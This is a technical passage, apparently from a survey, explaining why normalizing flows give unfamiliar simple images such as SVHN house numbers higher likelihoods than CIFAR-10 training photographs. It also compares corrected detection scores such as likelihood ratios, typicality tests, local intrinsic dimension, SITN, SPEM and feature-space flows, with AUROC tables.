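Kim and Yoon's noise experiment suggests that pixel variance is not the main factor in an ordinary Glow. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to SVHN reversed the ranking. Yet it raises each of SVHN's channel totals by only about 0.1, leaving them well below CIFAR-10's. Weak noise affects entropy much more than variance. Suppose data vary by 0.2 in one direction and 0.002 in another. Noise of 0.01 barely changes the total variance, but it makes the narrow direction five times as wide, which raises the entropy by 1.6 nats.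 Smooth images have many such narrow directions because neighbouring pixels can differ only slightly.

### High density with little probability

Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, ask how flows can assign high densities to simple, unfamiliar images but never generate them. Probability is roughly density times volume, so a thin enough region can have a high density but almost no probability.

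The example is a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions. The main component, which represents familiar data, is a sheet, wide in two directions and thin in the third. The rare component lies far away and is a thread, wide in one direction and thin in the other two. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 in the wide directions and 0.00001 in the thin ones, and the thread has a mixture weight of 0.001.

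| Component | Probability | Peak density | Probability divided by peak density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheet | 0.999 | 6,343 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Thread | 0.001 | 634,936 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ |

The last column measures the volume each component occupies. The thread's peak density is about 100 times the sheet's, even though only one sample in a thousand comes from the thread. Its log-density gains 11.5 nats because the thread is thin in an additional direction and loses 6.9 nats because of its low weight, so its peak is 4.6 nats higher than the sheet's.

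Each missing dimension shrinks the volume by the ratio of width to thickness, which is 100,000 in this example. Pope and colleagues estimate that SVHN has seven fewer intrinsic dimensions than CIFAR-10. If both datasets were 100 times as wide as they are thick, the seven missing dimensions would shrink the volume by a factor of 100⁷, or 10¹⁴. A flow could then give SVHN images the same density as CIFAR-10 images while assigning them a total probability of about 10⁻¹⁴.

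Kamkari and colleagues also use this argument to explain why the inversion goes only one way. If the unfamiliar data have more dimensions than the training data, they occupy a larger volume. A high density throughout that volume would require a large share of the total probability, so the flow would often generate such data, but in practice it does not.

Low dimension makes an inversion possible but does not determine whether it occurs. Kamkari and colleagues compared a flow and a diffusion model, both trained on Fashion-MNIST. For Fashion-MNIST against Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, the flow's likelihoods had an AUROC of 0.085 and the diffusion model's had an AUROC of 0.952. The images were the same, so the difference must come from the models. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, both kinds of model failed, with AUROCs of 0.063 and 0.064. To explain why flows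 give these particular images high densities, Kamkari and colleagues point to flows' tendency to rely on correlations between pixels.

The entropy and volume accounts largely describe the same effect, because thin data have low entropy. In the mixture, the thread's entropy is 11.5 nats lower than the sheet's. The two accounts make different assumptions about each distribution's support, the set of inputs it can produce. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem assume that familiar and unfamiliar data have the same support, while Kamkari and colleagues think it very plausible that no image could belong to both CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

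### Changing the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, question whether density should define anomalies at all. The same object can be represented in different ways, and an invertible change of representation keeps all the information. With unlimited data and a perfect model, they argue, such a change should not affect which objects count as anomalies, yet it can change how those objects rank by density.

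The battery lifetimes described earlier have the density 2·exp(−2t), with t in days. A battery that fails after 0.01 days has a density of 1.96, compared with 0.74 for one that fails after half a day. If we record the logarithm of the lifetime instead, the change-of-variables formula multiplies each density by t. The values become 0.02 and 0.37, so the early failure now looks more anomalous. Changing from days to hours would preserve the order, because it stretches every interval by the same factor.

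Le Lan and Dinh show how far such changes can go:

- For any strictly positive density, a suitable change of coordinates makes the distribution uniform. All points then have equal density, and neither low density nor the typical set can identify an anomaly.
- With mild conditions, one can choose almost any anomaly score in advance and find coordinates in which the density equals that score everywhere. The construction changes only one coordinate of the input.
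- In two or more dimensions, one can exchange the densities of any two points while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. The method rotates a small region so that the points trade places.

The last result applies directly to flows. Even if a flow's latent vectors follow a standard Gaussian perfectly, this does not determine which images lie near the origin.

The entropy explanation depends on the choice of coordinates, because an invertible change of coordinates can change entropy but not KL divergence. In the Gaussian example, KL(Q ‖ P) would still be 977 nats in coordinates where P is uniform on a cube with sides of length one, but P's entropy would be zero and Q's would be −977 nats. Both would then have an average log-likelihood of zero under P, so Q's advantage of 1,152 nats would vanish. Like KL divergence, density ratios don't depend on the choice of coordinates, because they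 compare two densities at the same point.

Even when nobody chooses coordinates to mislead a detector, ordinary pixel values depend on many design choices, including how a camera responds to light and how software shrinks the picture. Le Lan and Dinh construct an image in which most pixels are shades of black, about one in a thousand is white and even fewer are a particular dark grey. The black shades are spread over a larger range of values, so black and white pixels have the same density of about 0.001. The grey pixels have a density of 0.0001. An exact density model would therefore flag the grey pixels, although the white ones stand out to the eye.

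The argument shows that a density ranking needs a justification outside the density, but we cannot use it to predict which ranking a flow will produce. It is also weaker for digital images, because an invertible relabelling does not change the probabilities of discrete values. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that their construction does not apply directly to discrete inputs, though choices about which inputs to treat as identical can have a similar effect. Osada and colleagues observed higher latent likelihoods for simple images even in a flow that uses only whole numbers, so continuous coordinates cannot be the only cause.

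### Model error

Zhang and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that sampling from the true distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs would never produce a house number. The true density of house numbers would then be zero, and a perfect model would detect every one of them. On this view, the inversion is an error in the trained model. Changing coordinates would not raise the true density of house numbers either, since a density of zero remains zero.

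They also point out that if the supports do overlap, no detector could separate the two kinds of data without error, and a worse model could be the better detector. To demonstrate this, they treated a trained Glow model as the true source of data, trained a second Glow on 40,000 samples from it, and used both to detect CelebA portraits. The true model averaged 3.45 bits per dimension on its own samples and the copy 3.67, but the copy had the higher AUROC, 0.98 against 0.96.

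Even a good model can rank house numbers wrongly, because a small error in its density is enough to change the ranking. Zhang and colleagues show how small the error can be. Suppose there are a million familiar inputs, all equally probable, and 10,000 unfamiliar ones that never occur. A model that moves slightly more than 1% of the probability to the unfamiliar inputs makes each of them more probable than any familiar input. The average log-likelihood of familiar inputs falls only from −13.816 to −13.826 nats. With 100 unfamiliar inputs, moving about 0.01% is enough, and the average falls by 0.0001 nats. An error this small would not show up in generated samples or held-out likelihoods.

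Smooth images may well be such a small set, because far more combinations of pixels form textured patterns than smooth ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore rely on the same difference in volume as Kamkari and colleagues.

Maximum likelihood training makes such errors more likely. It heavily penalises a model for giving training data too little density, but only lightly penalises it for putting density in the wrong places, because this takes only a little probability away from the data. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) gives an example in which the best-fitting Gaussian peaks at zero, a value highly atypical of the data. This happens, for instance, if half the data lie near −1 and half near 1. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* also attributes most of the problem to training, provided that the model is flexible enough, and reports milder failures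 in flows built from dense networks.

Le Lan and Dinh reply that even the slightest Gaussian noise in either dataset makes the supports overlap. This is true, but overlap alone does not give house numbers a high density. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 per pixel value, and a house number is at a distance of 10 from the nearest noise-free photograph. Noise would have to account for the whole difference, so the log-density at the house number would be 500,000 nats lower than at the photograph.

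The source of the photographs could also produce house numbers directly, but extremely rarely. In the Gaussian example, Q's entropy is 2,129 nats lower than P's. If a source with P's entropy also produced data distributed like Q with any probability above exp(−2,129), those data would have the higher average log-density. No dataset could distinguish a probability that small from zero. Zhang and colleagues themselves call the assumption of separate supports untestable.

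Kamkari and colleagues accept that the supports are separate but reject poor model fit as the explanation. They found that flows also give unfamiliar images higher likelihoods than images the flows have generated themselves. A model fits its own samples perfectly by definition, so the inversion can occur without a mismatch between the model and the familiar data. This is good evidence against a generally poor fit, but it doesn't rule out the small errors that Zhang and colleagues describe, because those would hardly ever affect a generated sample. Kamkari and colleagues also allow that the model may be wrong within a region of small volume.

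Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem also concede that model fit may be part of the problem. If the supports were separate and the model perfect, KL(Q ‖ p) would be infinite and images of house numbers would have a log-likelihood of minus infinity, but actual flows give them finite, high values.

A better average fit is unlikely to fix the ranking. The Residual Flow fits CIFAR-10 better than RealNVP and Glow do but separates it from SVHN even less well. Removing the errors would require training the model specifically to lower the density away from the data, which is difficult when the unfamiliar data are unknown. Zhang and colleagues prove that no detector can do better than guessing on every possible kind of unfamiliar data. For example, one can reflect points from a standard Gaussian in the plane so that both coordinates always have the same sign. This changes the distribution without changing the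 log-likelihoods, so the change cannot be detected even with the true density.

### How much equal dimensions contribute

The ranking can invert even in models without the equal-dimension constraint. PixelCNN has no latent vector and a VAE can have far fewer latent coordinates than pixels, yet both rank SVHN above CIFAR-10. The ranking can also invert when the data do not lie on a low-dimensional surface. In the Gaussian example, both distributions fill all 3,072 dimensions and the model is perfect.

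The results for tabular data and for flows with narrow internal networks showed that equal dimensions do not always produce an inversion. Kim and colleagues also ran NICE on features that other networks had extracted from images and text, and it had a higher AUROC than six other deep detectors on nine of ten datasets. They estimated intrinsic dimensions of 23 for the CIFAR-10 features and 18 for the SVHN features, although each feature vector had 512 coordinates. A flow can therefore work well despite hundreds of surplus dimensions when the coordinates are suitable.

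Flows, PixelCNN and VAEs all spread probability over the full space of pixel values, so directions in which images hardly vary still affect the likelihood. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 pixel values, so if the images have 26 intrinsic dimensions, the other 3,046 dimensions are surplus. If a flow learned a band around house numbers that was 10% thinner in each surplus direction than the band around photographs, this alone would raise the log-density of house numbers by about 320 nats, given equal density along the surfaces the images lie near. A flow has to include the surplus directions because its latent and input dimensions match, but the other models include them for other reasons.

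A model restricted to a lower-dimensional surface measures density only along that surface. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem note that their identity does not directly apply to such models, and conjecture that entropy affects them less. They cite injective flows that, after training on Fashion-MNIST, correctly gave MNIST lower likelihoods. However, removing latent coordinates also changes which image details the flow can represent, so a better ranking could come from losing easily predicted pixel detail as well as from measuring density differently.

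## Better scores from an unchanged flow

A flow that gives house numbers higher likelihoods than photographs may still contain enough information to tell the two apart. Researchers have tried to use this information by changing the score without changing the trained flow. The best of these scores raise the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from below 0.1 to about 0.94. However, several do worse than the plain likelihood on dataset pairs that the likelihood already ranks correctly, and others need a second model or a batch of images from the same source. SPEM, a 2026 method, reaches 0.99, but almost all of its accuracy comes from a separate image classifier.

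### Likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio compares the flow's density p with the density p_b of a second model, called the background model:

score(x) = log p(x) − log p_b(x)

In 2019, Ren and colleagues proposed a detector that subtracts a background model's log-likelihood from the main model's and treats low scores as anomalous. They argued that background statistics dominate the likelihood and hide the features that define a class. The background model should learn those statistics and little else, so that the subtraction removes their contribution. Kim and Yoon train a second flow as the background model, with the same settings, on images in which they randomly alter pixels with a probability of 0.2.

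The subtraction also removes the entropy term that favours simple data. The average log-likelihood of data from a distribution Q contains the same term, −H(Q), under both models, so it cancels:

average score over Q = KL(Q ‖ p_b) − KL(Q ‖ p)

The same holds for the training distribution P. The ranking is right on average if the flow's advantage over the background model is larger on P than on Q.

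Cancelling the entropy does not guarantee this. In the earlier Gaussian example, Q has half the standard deviation of P, and the plain likelihood puts Q 1,152 nats above P. With a background model whose variance is 0.5 in every direction, P scores 1,152 nats above Q, which is the right order. With a background variance of 1.25, Q scores 230 nats above P. The order depends on how well the background model happens to fit unseen data.

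The results vary accordingly. Kim and Yoon raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN to 0.85 with both a Residual Flow and Glow, but Kamkari and colleagues got only 0.30 with their flow. The ratio can also make a working detector worse. For Glow trained on SVHN, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, Kim and Yoon report an AUROC of 0.992 for the plain likelihood and 0.108 for the ratio.

Another version replaces the background model with a flow trained on a general collection of images. Osada and colleagues tested several existing methods on flows for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and only this one had an AUROC above 0.6 on every OOD dataset, although it reached just 0.75 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. A general collection may include images similar to the anomalies, in which case the detector has already been trained on the kind of data it is meant to flag.

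Likelihood regret needs no background data, but it trains the model further on each test image to measure how much the log-likelihood rises. A related method, WAIC, trains several flows and subtracts the variance of their log-likelihoods from the mean. This should lower the scores of unfamiliar images if the flows disagree more about them. When Bomatter and colleagues tested WAIC with five continuous flows, the variances for familiar and unfamiliar images largely overlapped, and the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN was 0.33.

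### Compression in place of a background model

Serrà and colleagues proposed in 2020 to correct the likelihood with the size of the compressed image. If a lossless compressor such as PNG stores an image x in L(x) bits, the anomaly score is:

anomaly score(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

The first term is the number of bits a compression scheme built on the flow would need. A high score means that the flow compresses the input poorly compared with PNG.

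This score is in effect a likelihood ratio. A compressor that encodes an image in L bits implicitly assigns it a probability of about 2 to the power −L, so PNG acts as a background model that needs no training. The entropy cancels for the same reason as before, but the score now includes PNG's inefficiency, which can differ between datasets.

For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the correction has to offset a gap of 1.075 bits per dimension. Images of house numbers get a higher average anomaly score than the CIFAR-10 photographs only if PNG uses at least 1.075 more bits per dimension to encode the photographs.

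The table gives AUROCs for both kinds of correction. The Residual Flow and Glow results come from Kim and Yoon, and the continuous flow results come from Bomatter and colleagues.

| Training data | OOD data | Ratio, Residual Flow | Ratio, Glow | PNG, Residual Flow | PNG, Glow | PNG, continuous flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.851 | 0.848 | 0.794 | 0.872 | 0.782 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.446 | 0.855 | 0.800 | 0.974 | 0.077 |
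| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.183 | 0.515 | 0.574 | 0.756 | 0.224 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.964 | 0.108 | 0.991 | 0.527 | 0.729 |
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 0.087 | 0.988 | 0.341 | 0.971 | – |

Both corrections help on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the pair that made the problem famous. On other pairs, the same correction can work with one flow and fail with another. With the continuous flow trained on CelebA, the PNG correction made the inversion worse, because the plain likelihood had an AUROC of 0.179 against SVHN. Kamkari and colleagues also found that both corrections lose accuracy on the easy pairs. They point out that researchers often omit these pairs from comparisons, and they suspect that the methods "overfit" to the hard ones.

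A compression correction also needs a suitable compressor, which may not exist for less common kinds of data.

Osada and colleagues argue that adding the two quantities is too crude, and treat them as separate variables. They compute each training image's compressed size and the log-density of its latent vector, then fit a mixture of three Gaussians to these pairs. They flag a new image as anomalous if its pair is improbable under the mixture. The method uses both measures because compressed size alone cannot separate CIFAR-10 from CelebA, and latent density alone cannot separate it from SVHN. With a Residual Flow trained on CIFAR-10, they report AUROCs of 0.935 for SVHN and 0.999 for CelebA.

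When Kim and Yoon repeated the method with their own Residual Flow, they got 0.892 for SVHN but 0.405 for CelebA. Image preparation may explain part of this. The portraits in CelebA are larger than CIFAR-10 photographs, so researchers must resize one of the two sets, and resizing can leave traces that reveal which set an image came from. Bomatter and colleagues cite a diffusion-based detector whose AUROC on this pair was 0.999 with enlarged CIFAR-10 images and 0.502 with shrunken portraits. The two groups also used different compressors, JPEG2000 and PNG.

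### Typicality tests on batches

A typicality test flags likelihoods that are unusually high as well as those that are unusually low. For a batch of M inputs, the score is:

score = | average of −log p(x) over the batch − Ĥ |

Here Ĥ estimates the entropy of the model. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* uses the average of −log p(x) over the training images, which worked much better than an average over images generated by the model. The threshold is the 99th percentile of the scores of many random batches of M held-out normal images. The test needs no second model and no examples of anomalies.

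Averaging log-likelihoods over a batch makes small shifts easier to detect. Suppose the log-likelihoods of familiar and unfamiliar images have the same spread, but the unfamiliar mean is 1.5 standard deviations higher. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the test detects about 14% of single unfamiliar images. Because the standard deviation of the average shrinks with the square root of the batch size, the test detects about 32% of batches of two and 98% of batches of ten.

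For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of two-image SVHN batches and all ten-image ones, while flagging 1% of CIFAR-10 batches. With Fashion-MNIST as the training data, it flagged 14% of MNIST pairs and every batch of ten. An ordinary t-test on the mean log-likelihood flagged 44% of the SVHN pairs, so the test's success comes more from averaging over a batch than from the theory of typical sets.

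Larger batches don't help when the average likelihoods match. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged only about 20% of batches from CIFAR-100, even at 150 images per batch. CIFAR-100 is a similar collection of photographs with different classes. With Glow trained on CelebA, the average likelihood of CIFAR photographs was closer to Ĥ than that of new portraits, so no threshold can flag the photographs without also flagging the portraits.

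Batches also have to come from a single source. If only one image in ten is unfamiliar, the average moves a tenth as far as it would if they all were, and a flagged batch doesn't show which image caused the alarm. Batch scoring therefore doesn't suit a self-driving car, which has to judge each scene as it comes.

The test is less dependable when applied to single images. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, Kim and Yoon report an AUROC of 0.887 with a Residual Flow and 0.493 with Glow. Bomatter and colleagues got 0.790 with a continuous flow. The images their test scored as most anomalous were CIFAR-10 photographs with plain backgrounds, whose likelihoods are far above average.

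They also tried density of states estimation (DoSE), which checks whether an image's log-likelihood, base term and volume term each have a value that is common among training images. It reached 0.802 for SVHN but only 0.432 for CelebA, and it flagged some of the same plain photographs.

### Likelihood and local intrinsic dimension

If simple images get high densities because the flow squeezes them into a tiny volume, a detector could measure the squeezing directly. Kamkari and colleagues do this with the local intrinsic dimension (LID), the number of directions in which the flow's distribution extends around a given image. Their detector flags x if either of two conditions holds:

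log p(x) < ψ_L or LID(x) < ψ_D

The thresholds ψ_L and ψ_D come from normal data. An image of a house number can pass the first condition because its likelihood is high and still fail the second.

Strictly speaking, the LID of a flow always equals the number of input coordinates, because an invertible map keeps every dimension. But the flow's distribution can be so thin in some directions that Kamkari and colleagues leave them out of the count. They compute the Jacobian of the map from latent vector to image and take its singular values, which measure how far the map stretches each of a set of perpendicular latent directions. Their LID estimate is the number of singular values above a cut-off τ.

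For example, a flow that maps (z₁, z₂) to (z₁, 0.001·z₂) has singular values of 1 and 0.001. With τ = 0.01, its estimated LID is 1, although it has two latent coordinates. Kamkari and colleagues choose τ so that the estimates for training images match those of a standard method, which counts the main directions in which an image's nearest neighbours vary. They don't need to find neighbours for test images.

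| Training data | OOD data | Likelihood | Dual threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.391 | 0.655 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Omniglot | 0.085 | 0.864 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.996 | 0.996 |

These figures somewhat overstate the method's performance. A detector with one threshold has one detection rate for each false-alarm rate. With two thresholds, a user who accepts 5% false alarms can let them all come from the likelihood test, all from the LID test, or from any mix of the two, and each choice can give a different detection rate. Kamkari and colleagues compute the AUROC from the best pair of thresholds at every false-alarm rate, but a user can identify that pair only by looking at the anomalies. A user who has to fix both thresholds in advance should expect a lower detection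 rate.

This procedure is also why the method loses nothing on the easy dataset pairs. Setting ψ_D to zero turns it back into the plain likelihood detector, so the best pair of thresholds can never do worse. But the improvement from 0.063 to 0.936 is too large to come from the choice of thresholds alone, since the plain likelihood was useless there. This is good evidence that the flow represents house numbers as lower-dimensional.

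The method requires computing the full Jacobian and its singular values for every test image. Bomatter and colleagues consider this manageable for flows such as Glow but prohibitive for modern continuous flows.

### Tests on the latent vector

A well-trained flow turns familiar images into Gaussian noise. Unfamiliar images should turn into something else, and a detector can look for the difference without using the likelihood. Flows trained on CIFAR-10 give SVHN images latent vectors with the usual norm, so checking the norm is not enough. Two newer methods examine the vector in more detail.

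Jiang, Sun and Yu (2022), in *Revisiting Flow Generative Models for Group-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*, test batches of images in four steps:

1. Map each image in the batch to its latent vector.
2. Draw 50 random directions in the latent space and project every vector onto each of them. A batch of ten images gives ten numbers per direction.
3. For each direction, compute the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of these numbers and that of a standard Gaussian.
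4. Average the distances. A high average marks the batch as anomalous.

Random directions can reveal differences that don't show up in individual coordinates. For example, if two latent coordinates each follow a standard Gaussian but have a correlation of 0.8, the variance along the diagonal where one rises as the other falls is 0.2 instead of 1. A theorem guarantees that, under mild conditions, a single random direction almost surely distinguishes any two different distributions. However, it assumes the projected distributions are known exactly, and ten images give only a rough estimate of them.

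Real flows do not turn even their training images into perfect Gaussian noise, so a second version of the test compares the batch with projected training images. Jiang and colleagues ran this version on RealNVP with batches of ten, alongside the typicality test and a method that fits a Gaussian to the batch's latent vectors.

| Training data | OOD data | Typicality | Fitted Gaussian | Random projections |
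|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| CIFAR-100 | CelebA | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Random projections never fail outright here, while each of the other methods does so once. But random projections are weak on LSUN and barely better than guessing at distinguishing CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100.

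The test works on any set of vectors, so Jiang and colleagues also ran it on raw pixels. Detection was generally better in the latent space, especially with SVHN as the training data, so the flow does help. A better flow does not necessarily help more. A small Glow model scored 0.99 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, while a larger one that generated much better images scored 0.95.

Bomatter and colleagues apply the same idea to single images. The coordinates of a 3,072-dimensional standard Gaussian are independent standard Gaussians, so a single latent vector can be treated as a large sample. Their method, Signal in the Noise (SITN), checks two properties of this sample.

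The first is whether the values follow a standard Gaussian. SITN sorts them from z₍₁₎ to z₍D₎ and computes the Anderson–Darling statistic:

A = −D − Σᵢ (2i − 1)/D · [ln Φ(z₍ᵢ₎) + ln(1 − Φ(z₍D+1−i₎))]

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian value is at most z. A wrong mean, wrong variance or distorted shape increases A.

The order of the coordinates does not affect A, so SITN also checks for patterns. It splits the latent vector into waves of different frequencies and divides the standard deviation of their power by the mean. For pure noise this ratio is about 1. A regular pattern concentrates power in a few frequencies, which raises the ratio. SITN converts both statistics into percentiles among held-out normal images and uses the higher percentile as the anomaly score.

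| Training data | OOD data | Likelihood | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.671 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.986 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.910 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.986 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.996 |

SITN also had the highest average AUROC on 19 kinds of corrupted CIFAR-10 images, 0.85 compared with 0.59 for the likelihood and 0.78 for DoSE. It detected JPEG artefacts with an AUROC of 0.97, where the likelihood was below chance, but reached only 0.60 for altered contrast. The method also takes little computation, because it needs the path from image to noise but not the divergence along it, and the two statistics take almost no time to compute.

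Its main known failure is again on images with plain backgrounds. The flow leaves large uniform areas visible in the latent vector, even for CIFAR-10 photographs, and the Anderson–Darling statistic then wrongly flags these images as out-of-distribution. Bomatter and colleagues suspect that the design of their network is the cause.

A deeper limitation is that, in theory, an unfamiliar image need not produce unusual noise. Rotating a standard Gaussian leaves it unchanged, so adding a random rotation to the end of a perfect flow gives another perfect flow with the same likelihoods. But the rotation would make any latent vector of typical length look like ordinary noise, and SITN would not detect anything unusual. SITN works because actual flows preserve the layout of the image in the latent vector, where the edges of a digit, for example, remain visible. The projection test for batches does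 not depend on this preserved layout, because it already uses random directions.

### Scoring part of a recording

In a long recording, one mispronounced sound has little effect on the total likelihood. Cao and colleagues therefore score only the coordinates that matter and treat the others as context. They use F5-TTS, a continuous flow for speech synthesis pretrained on roughly 100,000 hours of recordings, to find mispronounced sounds in 5,180 recordings of children reading aloud.

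A speech recogniser first determines which part of the recording corresponds to which sound. The flow then carries the whole recording back to noise, so every coordinate still influences the path. For the score, Cao and colleagues keep only the target coordinates S:

log p_S = log p_Z(z_S) − ∫₀¹ Σ_{i in S} ∂v_i/∂x_i dt

This is the usual formula for a continuous flow, with the base term and the divergence restricted to S. Leaving out the other coordinates keeps changes in the speaker's voice or the background noise from affecting the score. The score is not a normalised density, so Cao and colleagues also compute relative scores, which compare the same sound under different conditions.

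In one example, a mispronounced vowel in "cat" received a higher likelihood than a correct one, while pure noise was easy to recognise. Likelihood inversion occurs in speech too, at least for individual sounds. It was not the general pattern, because over the whole collection the likelihood had an AUROC of 0.641 and the relative likelihood had one of 0.668.

The shape of the path was more informative. Flow matching trains on straight lines between noise and data, so familiar sounds should follow nearly straight paths. A relative score based on how closely the path keeps to its overall direction reached 0.738, slightly above a traditional pronunciation detector (0.723) but far below the best dedicated one (0.915). Without the comparison between conditions, the path score was 0.516, which is close to guessing.

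### SPEM and the role of the flow

Adding noise to an image lowers its likelihood under a flow. Kim and Yoon turn this into a detector, Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation (SPEM), which adds more noise to images that look less familiar. It uses ResNet-152, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, to judge familiarity:

1. Run all training images through ResNet-152 and store the resulting features.
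2. Do the same for the test image, and find its highest cosine similarity λ to any stored feature vector. A value of 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction.
3. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation (1 − λ)·α to every pixel value, with α = 0.4.
4. Use the flow's log-likelihood of the noisy image as the score.

An image with a similarity of 0.9 gets noise of 0.04, or about 10 of the 256 pixel levels. At a similarity of 0.6, the noise is 0.16, or about 41 levels. Noise of 0.01 was already enough to move house numbers below photographs, so these larger amounts can easily reverse the ranking.

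Kim and Yoon also tested a version that discards the image and gives the flow only the noise, with α = 0.1. In addition, they measured how well λ detects OOD images by itself, with no flow at all. These are the AUROCs with a Residual Flow:

| Training data | OOD data | Likelihood | SPEM | Noise only | λ alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.026 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.028 | 0.936 | 0.946 | 0.953 |
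| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.635 | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.880 | 0.921 | 0.944 | 0.945 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

λ alone did at least as well as SPEM on nine of the ten pairs Kim and Yoon tested. On the tenth, SPEM was ahead by 0.0003. They acknowledge this and don't claim that SPEM beats λ.

In the noise-only version, the flow just measures how strong the noise is, which can be done from the length of the noise vector alone. A vector of 3,072 Gaussian values with standard deviation s has a length of about 55.4·s, and this length determines s to within about 1.3%. λ can then be calculated from s. The noise therefore encodes the classifier's output, and the flow recovers it with a small error, which would explain why the results fall just short of those for λ.

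Kim and Yoon conclude instead that entropy, not image content, governs a flow's likelihoods. Their experiment does show that likelihoods respond strongly to noise. But it cannot show that a flow detects unfamiliar images after noise is added, because choosing how much noise to add has already separated them from familiar ones.

To show that the flow can contribute, Kim and Yoon replaced λ with random numbers that were only slightly higher for familiar images. These numbers alone had an AUROC of about 0.76, and SPEM raised it to between 0.78 and 0.82. However, all three tests used a flow trained on SVHN, whose plain likelihoods score at least 0.995 on the same pairs, so adding the random numbers made detection much worse than using the flow alone.

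Another test used MNIST digits as the familiar data and 15 kinds of corrupted digits as the OOD data. SPEM and λ performed nearly equally. SPEM's largest advantage was 0.009, for altered brightness, and its largest deficit was 0.020, for digits of a different size.

The choice of classifier matters more. With the same type of flow, the AUROC for Fashion-MNIST against MNIST was 0.964 with features from the smaller ResNet-50, 0.862 with ResNet-101 and 0.921 with ResNet-152.

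## Fitting the flow to compressed features

A flow must have as many latent coordinates as input coordinates, but its input does not have to be an image. In a two-stage detector, a separate network, the encoder, first reduces each image to a shorter list of numbers, its features, and an ordinary flow then learns the density of these features. Flows trained this way on CIFAR-10 usually give images of house numbers lower likelihoods than photographs. But their detection accuracy depends heavily on the encoder and is lower for unfamiliar images that resemble the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that feature-based detectors make errors that no better density model can remove.

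### Training and scoring

The encoder is usually an existing image classifier. Just before its final layer, which computes a score for each class, the classifier represents the image as a vector of features. ResNet-18, a common classifier, has 512 of them. The detector works in three steps:

1. Run each training image through the encoder, keeping the encoder's weights fixed, and store the feature vector.
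2. Train a flow on the stored vectors by maximum likelihood.
3. Score a new image by the log-likelihood that the flow assigns to its features, and apply a threshold as with pixels.

The flow's latent and input dimensions still match, but for CIFAR-10 both are now 512 instead of 3,072. Most of those 512 dimensions are probably still surplus.

The likelihood is exact for the flow's distribution over features, but it is not a density over images. The encoder reduces dimension, so its Jacobian is not square, and many images can share the same features. Suppose normal data follow a standard Gaussian in the plane, anomalies differ only in having x₂ = 50, and the encoder keeps only x₁. Even a flow that fits x₁ perfectly has an AUROC of 0.5.

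No encoder can increase the KL divergence between two distributions, so compression never adds evidence that an image is unfamiliar. It can still make likelihood a better detection score by removing the easily predicted pixel detail that gives simple images high likelihoods.

### The 2020 embedding experiment

Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet that represents each image with 1,792 features. They trained a separate RealNVP model with eight coupling layers on each dataset's features. The table compares these models' AUROCs with those of RealNVP models trained on pixels.

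| Training data | OOD data | Pixels | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.060 | 0.733 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.560 | >0.999 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.063 | >0.999 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.677 | >0.999 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.984 | >0.999 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.990 | >0.999 |

Kirichenko and colleagues attribute the gain to the content of the features. The feature vectors have more than half as many coordinates as the images, so high dimension alone cannot explain why flows fail on pixels. Kim and colleagues still found the inversion with only 30 components per image, which supports this explanation.

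However, the experiment changed more than the content of the input. Features have no grid of similar neighbours for a coupling layer to exploit, and EfficientNet had learned from a large collection of labelled photographs, knowledge the pixel flows lacked. The comparison does not separate these effects from the effect of the change in content.

### Feature density estimation

In *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*, Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024) developed the idea into a practical detector. They trained a ten-block Glow model on a classifier's features for one epoch (a single pass through the training data). The table compares their detector with the best of three or four detectors that use the classifier's class scores. The encoder is a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

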